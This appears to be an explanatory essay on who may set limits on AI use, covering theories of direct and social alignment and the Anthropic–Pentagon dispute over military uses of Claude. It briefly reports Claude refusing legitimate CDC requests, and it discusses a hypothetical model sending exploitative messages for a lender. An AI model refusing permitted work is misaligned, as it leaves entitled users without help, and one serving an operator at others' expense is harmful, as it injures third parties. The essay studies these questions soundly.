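Because people disagree about what is morally right, Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could fairly accept, rather than for the one true moral theory. These might be principles that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights, or the results of a fair vote. They might also be the principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. For example, someone who didn't know whether they would be the landlord or a mother of four would probably let landlords refuse a family too big for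 the flat, but not one that could fit in it and pay the rent.

The economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit drew a simpler distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A system is *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it also serves the people it affects. Let $u(a)$ be what the operator gains from an action $a$, and $h(a)$ what everyone else loses. In the simplest version, a directly aligned system chooses the action with the highest $u(a)$, and a socially aligned one chooses the action with the highest $u(a) - h(a)$.

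Suppose a payday lender asks a model to write the most profitable text message. An honest message earns \$10 per customer and does no harm. A message aimed at people who have just lost money gambling earns \$14 but costs each customer \$30. A perfectly aligned model, in the direct sense, sends the second message, and society loses \$16 per customer instead of gaining \$10. A more capable model might find a message that earns \$16 and costs each customer \$50. Making the model more obedient or more capable makes the outcome worse because the problem is the lender's goal.

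Korinek and Balwit therefore treat the two kinds of alignment as different problems. Engineers can work on direct alignment by making systems follow their operators' goals more reliably. Social alignment involves conflicts between people, so it also requires laws and other norms, and someone has to decide what these should be. Adding up gains and losses will not settle that alone, because if the landlord disliked children intensely enough, the total could favour refusing them.

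### Being right does not confer a right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the ability to make the best decision does not give someone the right to make it. Suppose you are a brilliant investor and your friend wastes money on risky shares. You would manage her savings better than she does, fairly and for her benefit, but you still have no right to take them over.

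Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: whether it is used for acceptable ends, whether it is used in the right way, and whether the right person holds it. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency belong to the second question. Legitimacy belongs to the third, which good answers to the first two do not settle. Stone and Mittelstadt object that critics of automation, including Wang and colleagues, often attack a system's legitimacy by pointing to its errors. Readers may then infer that an accurate and fair system would be legitimate, although Wang and colleagues say that it might not be.

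Public acceptance is not enough either, because people can be wrong about whether an organisation deserves its power. Volkswagen had a good reputation until people learned that it had cheated on emissions tests. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated decisions, because people stop questioning systems they use every day, software looks objective, and companies keep the details secret.

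Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with *new* power, so not every new program needs a vote. A company that already has the legal right to hire staff may not need fresh permission to use hiring software. But when courts began using COMPAS, its maker gained influence over who went to jail, which had previously belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to make such power legitimate.

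| Source of legitimacy | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People agree to the power, knowing what it involves and having a reasonable alternative | A defendant cannot choose a court without a risk score, and poorer people usually have fewer alternatives |
| Public reason | Those in power rely on reasons that no reasonable person would reject | Reasonable people agree on basic liberties but not on details, such as how many false alarms are acceptable |
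| Democratic authorisation | Everyone has equal influence over who gets the power and what limits apply | Money and education give some people more influence than others |

They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. They answer the objection that voters know little about machine learning by arguing that voters don't need to. Legislatures decide who may sell insurance and forbid certain kinds of discrimination, but leave individual premiums to the insurers. Legislatures could treat AI in the same way.

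But people with the right to decide can still decide badly. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, imagine a majority voting to deny a minority education and health insurance. Even someone who accepted the majority's authority to make laws could think this law was wrong and refuse to help carry it out. Refusing to help also needs less justification than deciding for others. You may decline to buy risky shares for a friend even though you have no right to run her finances, because she can use another broker. That reason doesn't apply if you are the only broker available to her.

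### The candidates

**Developers** can limit purposes in several ways. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The best argument for letting developers set limits is that they know how their models fail and can protect people long before a legislature acts. A company is also partly responsible for what it knowingly helps customers do.

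Developers' limits can be clumsy, though. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public-health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A model that cannot check who is asking will sometimes refuse legitimate requests and sometimes help people who have bad reasons for asking. And if a few companies supply everyone, their rules start to resemble laws that nobody voted for. Stone and Mittelstadt worry about this even when the system is helpful. Their example is a British trial of a ChatGPT-based assistant for government websites, which gave OpenAI some control over how the public deals with the state.

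**Customers** know far more than developers about what they will use a system for. A novelist may need to write a convincing poisoner, and a hospital may need to discuss lethal doses. We let people buy kitchen knives and word processors without explaining themselves to the manufacturer, and punish those who use them to commit a crime. Leaving the decision to customers works well when they bear most of the consequences, but badly for the lender's text messages, which are what the customer ordered but mostly affect the people who receive them.

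Meinard and Tsoukiàs make a similar point about experts who build models for clients. They call a model valid if it makes sense to the expert and answers the client's question, but its legitimacy also involves people other than the expert and client. Around 1970 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised New York's fire department on where to put its fire stations. The work was technically successful, but politicians and trade unions fought over it, which made the solutions much less effective. Meinard and Tsoukiàs conclude that the model was valid but not legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt would want more evidence, since neither opposition nor acceptance proves whether a decision is legitimate.

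**Elected governments** can set one rule for every developer and customer and enforce it, and voters can remove them if they dislike it. The EU's list of banned practices shows that governments can ban purposes as well as faulty products. Of the groups that could decide, they have the best claim to do so for everyone. But they are slow, and they sometimes buy these systems themselves, so a government that wants to watch its critics is unlikely to ban the software it would use.

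**Affected communities** bear the consequences and often notice harms that others miss. In Amsterdam, the council that represented welfare recipients objected to the city's fraud model long before the pilot failed. Giving such groups the final say is harder to defend, because taxpayers also have an interest in preventing welfare fraud, and *Slurry-as-a-Service* shows how a community's values can endanger some of its own members. Meinard and Tsoukiàs propose a more modest standard, under which whoever recommends a decision must seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. They also require the justification to convince its audience, but that would let anyone block a good decision by being stubborn.

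**Engineers** often know about a project before the public does, and it cannot go ahead if all of them refuse to build it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Refusing to build something does not require authority over anyone else, which makes it easier to justify than a ban. But an employer can usually replace one engineer who refuses, and the effects of a successful protest may not last. Google also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in 2025. Engineers' consciences also differ, so those who refuse should follow Buchanan's advice to Weizenbaum and give reasons that other people can examine.

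These claims are compatible when, for example, a hospital hears from patients and then chooses uses for a model that the law and the developer's policy both allow. The difficulty comes when a customer wants a legal use that the developer does not allow.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, disagreed over which military uses of Claude were acceptable. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits on military use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

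On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

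Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of objection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That is an objection to fitness for task, and a sufficiently reliable model would remove it. Anthropic's main objection to mass domestic surveillance was to the purpose itself, which it considers a violation of fundamental rights. A better model would not remove this objection, because it would make the surveillance more thorough. Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

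### Who may judge a lawful purpose?

The government answered that the law and elected leaders decide what the military may do. Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and his appointees. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that "unelected tech executives" should not overrule the American people. This is an argument from democratic authorisation. If Congress has allowed something and voters have chosen the person in command, it is hard to see why a supplier's opinion should count for more.

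The Pentagon also had a practical worry about relying on Anthropic during operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the military call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier who might have to approve a decision during a battle.

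Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to say what its own product could safely do and to decline to supply it for certain uses. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another company if it wanted one without such limits. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of ten million phones. Analysts could follow a few hundred of the owners, but a model might follow them all. The purchase may be legal only because nobody expected tracking on that scale when the law was made.

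The phrase "all lawful uses" also doesn't specify who judges what is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually judge first. People often don't know the government is watching them, so they cannot ask a court to review the surveillance, and courts hesitate to interfere in military matters. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend one of the designations while the case continued. The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

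Anthropic seems right that a supplier may refuse, at least while other suppliers are available. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, so one company's refusal could not block any military use. The government's argument would be much stronger if every leading developer refused the same use, because together they would be setting national policy. Even then, the argument would support having Congress decide whether to compel them, but it would not show that the government may punish a company for refusing.

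### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on 27 August, but the appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's decision.

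| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or otherwise subverting a system | Any person manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot alter or shut down a model that the military has deployed | It shapes how each new version behaves, and the military will need new versions |
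| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

The courts were applying different definitions, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers. But they disagreed with her about why the government had acted. Lin noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he considered Anthropic a saboteur. She also pointed out that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

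Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas remarked at the appeals court hearing in May that AI would be totally different in three months. His majority opinion accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. It was enough that the company could train a later version in a way that made it fail during an operation.

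This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every developer shapes its models by training them, and many train them to refuse some requests. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the words around it in the statute include "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply-chain security, because a supplier that states its limits openly in a contract gives the customer a chance to go elsewhere, which a saboteur does not. An early analysis in Lawfare also concluded that the designation went further than the law allowed, though it granted that the government had reason to worry about Claude's reliability as a product.

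Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Their support is also a form of professional refusal, since the Pentagon would probably turn to companies like theirs to replace Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in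 three major cases since 2018.

Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a company that will not supply AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, not on whether those uses are acceptable. The Pentagon can still buy a model from a company with no such limits if Anthropic wins, and Anthropic can still refuse to sell if it loses. Congress could forbid either use for every supplier, or expressly permit it, and voters could then hold its members responsible for the choice.
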